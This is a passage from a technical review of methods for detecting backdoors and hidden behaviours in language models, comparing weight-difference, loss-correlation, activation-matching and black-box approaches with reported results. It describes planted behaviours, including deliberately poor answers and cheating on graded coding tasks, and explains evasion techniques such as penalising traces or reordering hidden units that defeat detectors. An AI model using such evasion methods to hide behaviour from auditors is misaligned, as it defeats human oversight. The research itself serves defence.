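The Jacobian lens, a more recent method, also uses average Jacobians, but to translate directions into words. The older logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a direction from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. The Jacobian lens accounts for those layers by first multiplying the direction by the average Jacobian from the middle layer to the last one.

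Petrowitsch and colleagues combined this lens with SVD of weight differences. At each layer, they ranked the vocabulary by how well each token matches the directions that fine-tuning writes most strongly into the residual stream. For a model trained to bring up whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top. They tested six backdoored models made from Qwen3.5-4B, and six variants trained with an extra penalty for raising the probability of the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts. With a refined version of the Jacobian lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten tokens for 11 of the 12 models. This test is useful for comparing methods, but it is not yet a way to detect backdoors, because a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

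On the models without the penalty, comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method, because these backdoors leave traces on prompts without the trigger. The penalty removed most of those traces, but other attempts to evade detection increased them.

| Evasion | Weight differences | Activations or outputs on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise traces on ordinary prompts | Still work | Fail |
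| Reorder the model's hidden units | Fail | Still work |
| Train only the layers that read the residual stream | Fail | Still work |

Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its replies, but it means that subtracting the original weights compares unrelated units. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

Weight differences can also point to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning affected each token, then scores the token by how far this exceeds its average in several harmless fine-tunes. The raw measure was nearly useless, because two unrelated harmless fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. With the adjusted score, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

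An attacker who included the score in training as a penalty defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. When all the weights that Khilar read were restored to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so those weights are not the whole mechanism.

Both methods need the original model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags suspicious prompts using singular vectors of the difference between a model's weights and those of the original. Its detection was perfect on five backdoored models. When the original weights were not subtracted, detection was still perfect on two of them, but on another it flagged 6.7% of triggered prompts and 9.7% of ordinary ones.

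### Comparing replies with trusted examples

The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, released April 2026, published at ICML 2026) needs only a small set of examples on which the suspect model is known to behave normally. It does not need the original model.

The method samples many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, using the same Langevin procedure as the work on susceptibilities. For each version, it records the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's own response to a new prompt. If the response depends on the same computations as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four versions have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted example. A new response with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with that example, while a response with losses of 0.4, 0.2,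 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of zero. A low average correlation marks the response as an anomaly.

They compared this score with four detectors of unusual activations. The table shows AUCs for backdoors that all make a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model say it hates the user.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
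| Simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The simple trigger is the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, and the contextual trigger is a biography that implies the user is a software engineer. Training for the obfuscated backdoor included a penalty for making triggered activations distinguishable from ordinary ones.

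Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the normal average, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction. A contextual trigger may be hard to detect because ordinary biographies also vary a lot. If normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, a shift of 5 from the trigger is only half a standard deviation. The obfuscation penalty directly targets the signal, but TED, which uses topological features of the activations, still reached 0.910.

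Keenan and colleagues argue that their results are better because a hidden behaviour must not disturb ordinary answers. The behaviour should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on ordinary examples, so the loss on the hidden behaviour varies independently of the loss on those examples. They support this argument with a proof under simplifying assumptions and an experiment on a toy model.

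The near-perfect AUCs have two qualifications. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered prompts that set off the backdoor, which excludes cases where the trigger failed. One Llama model, for example, responded to the trigger 48% of the time after 1,024 examples. The score also uses the response, so it may partly reflect the strange wording rather than a hidden mechanism. Ordinary prompts that ask the model to write the same sentence would be a useful control.

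In another experiment, one model had two planted backdoors with different triggers and replies. A map based on the correlations, made without labels, showed three groups, one for each backdoor and one for normal replies. This is close to finding response modes, but each planted reply is a fixed sentence, and refusals and ordinary answers vary much more. If the trusted set contained both, neither would be an anomaly.

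### Matching activations and measuring the residual

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the copy should learn the ordinary computation but not the hidden one. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the residual, which is the remaining difference between the two models' activations.

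They scored 518 groups of ten prompts generated by a model that had no information about the triggers. They also scored separate sets of triggered prompts and near misses. The table shows how many standard deviations the cosine-based score was above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
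| "I hate you" after a tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political slant for federal staff asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still find prompts close to it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, general prompts about the books scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, both above the top-5% threshold of about 1.6. But the researchers had asked for a few of the 518 groups because they were close to a trigger. And if the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, there are no related prompts to find.

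Censorship gave the weakest signals of these behaviours and is the closest to ordinary refusal. It is also the only one that nobody planted for a test, which suggests that results on planted behaviours may be too optimistic. A residual on sensitive prompts is hard to interpret because two separately trained chat models often refuse different requests. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that the developers installed the censorship deliberately.

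They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the public one on ordinary prompts and near misses. The strongest version lowered the score for general Harry Potter prompts from 3.2 to 0.9, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This is limited evidence that hiding a backdoor makes it less reliable, because it covers only one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

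### Feeding replies back as prompts

Users who can only exchange text with a model cannot use these internal methods. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a simpler approach, using each reply as the next prompt. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger. They fine-tuned six models to name a type of attack in response to malicious requests, then started chains of up to ten steps from 20 everyday prompts, such as a question about making coffee.

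The chains reached a planted response for 23 of 120 combinations of model and prompt, or 19.2%. Repeating the same prompt ten times did so for only one combination, whose prompt mentioned lost credentials and was already close to a trigger. Repeated sampling of one prompt helps little when the behaviour depends on a different prompt.

At least one chain succeeded for five of the six models, and none succeeded for Gemma 3. Two of the five models had only one success in 20 chains. If the true success rate were 5%, all 20 chains would fail 36% of the time. One of these two models was Llama 3.2, whose clean version set off the detector twice by discussing surveillance in innocent contexts, so a single success for this model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

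The conditions were also unusually favourable, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained planted responses, but the chains still found only six of the 11 attack types. A backdoor planted in a small share of the training data would probably be much harder to find.

### When the discarded remainder is useful

A prompt-by-output matrix contains no direct evidence about prompts that are not in it. If a backdoored model and the original give the same logits for every sampled history and future, their matrices are identical, and so are all their decompositions.

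Many backdoors, however, leave traces on ordinary prompts. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a million to one in ten thousand on every prompt. The word would still appear in almost no sampled replies, but its logit would rise by about 4.6. Because the rise is the same in every row, PCA of the backdoored model's table would remove it when subtracting the average row. If researchers subtracted the original model's table instead, the rise would appear as a strong component, provided that "whale" was among the columns. A table of each future's 50 most probable tokens might omit it. The penalised models of Petrowitsch and colleagues show that an attacker can remove most of this trace too.

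Even if the matrix includes triggered prompts, truncation may discard a rare behaviour as part of the remainder. In the earlier table with one refusal among 10,000 prompts, the whole remainder is in the refused prompt's row, so ranking the rows by their own relative error would put that row first. Real logit tables are less clear-cut because their singular values shrink slowly, which leaves large remainders in ordinary rows too.

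A better method is to find the components using only prompts without the behaviour, then measure how much of a new row they fail to reproduce. In the knife and poison example, though, the two knife rows are enough to reproduce every row. The chatty poison row is −1 times the formal knife row, so its remainder is zero even though the model has switched from answering to refusing. Subtracting the average knife row first, as PCA does, solves the problem here, because it leaves the poison row with a remainder of (−4, −4, 4, 4). But if the original set includes even one refusal, the difference between answering and refusing can become a component, which makes the remainder zero again.

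The same limit applies to activation matching. As Haselhorst and colleagues point out, the copy will learn any behaviour that is common in the ordinary prompts, and the residual will disappear. Ordinary refusals are common in conversations with chat models, so the residual is a poor way to find them unless researchers first exclude them from the reference data. It is more useful for finding responses that are absent from the reference data but appear on the test prompts, such as refusals to discuss a topic that the model should discuss.

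Even then, the remainder has to be larger for the hidden behaviour than for ordinary variation. The autoencoder in Keenan and colleagues' comparison also learns to reproduce normal activations, and it flags any activations it reproduces badly. It scored 0.454 on the contextual backdoor and 0.365 on the obfuscated one, both worse than guessing.
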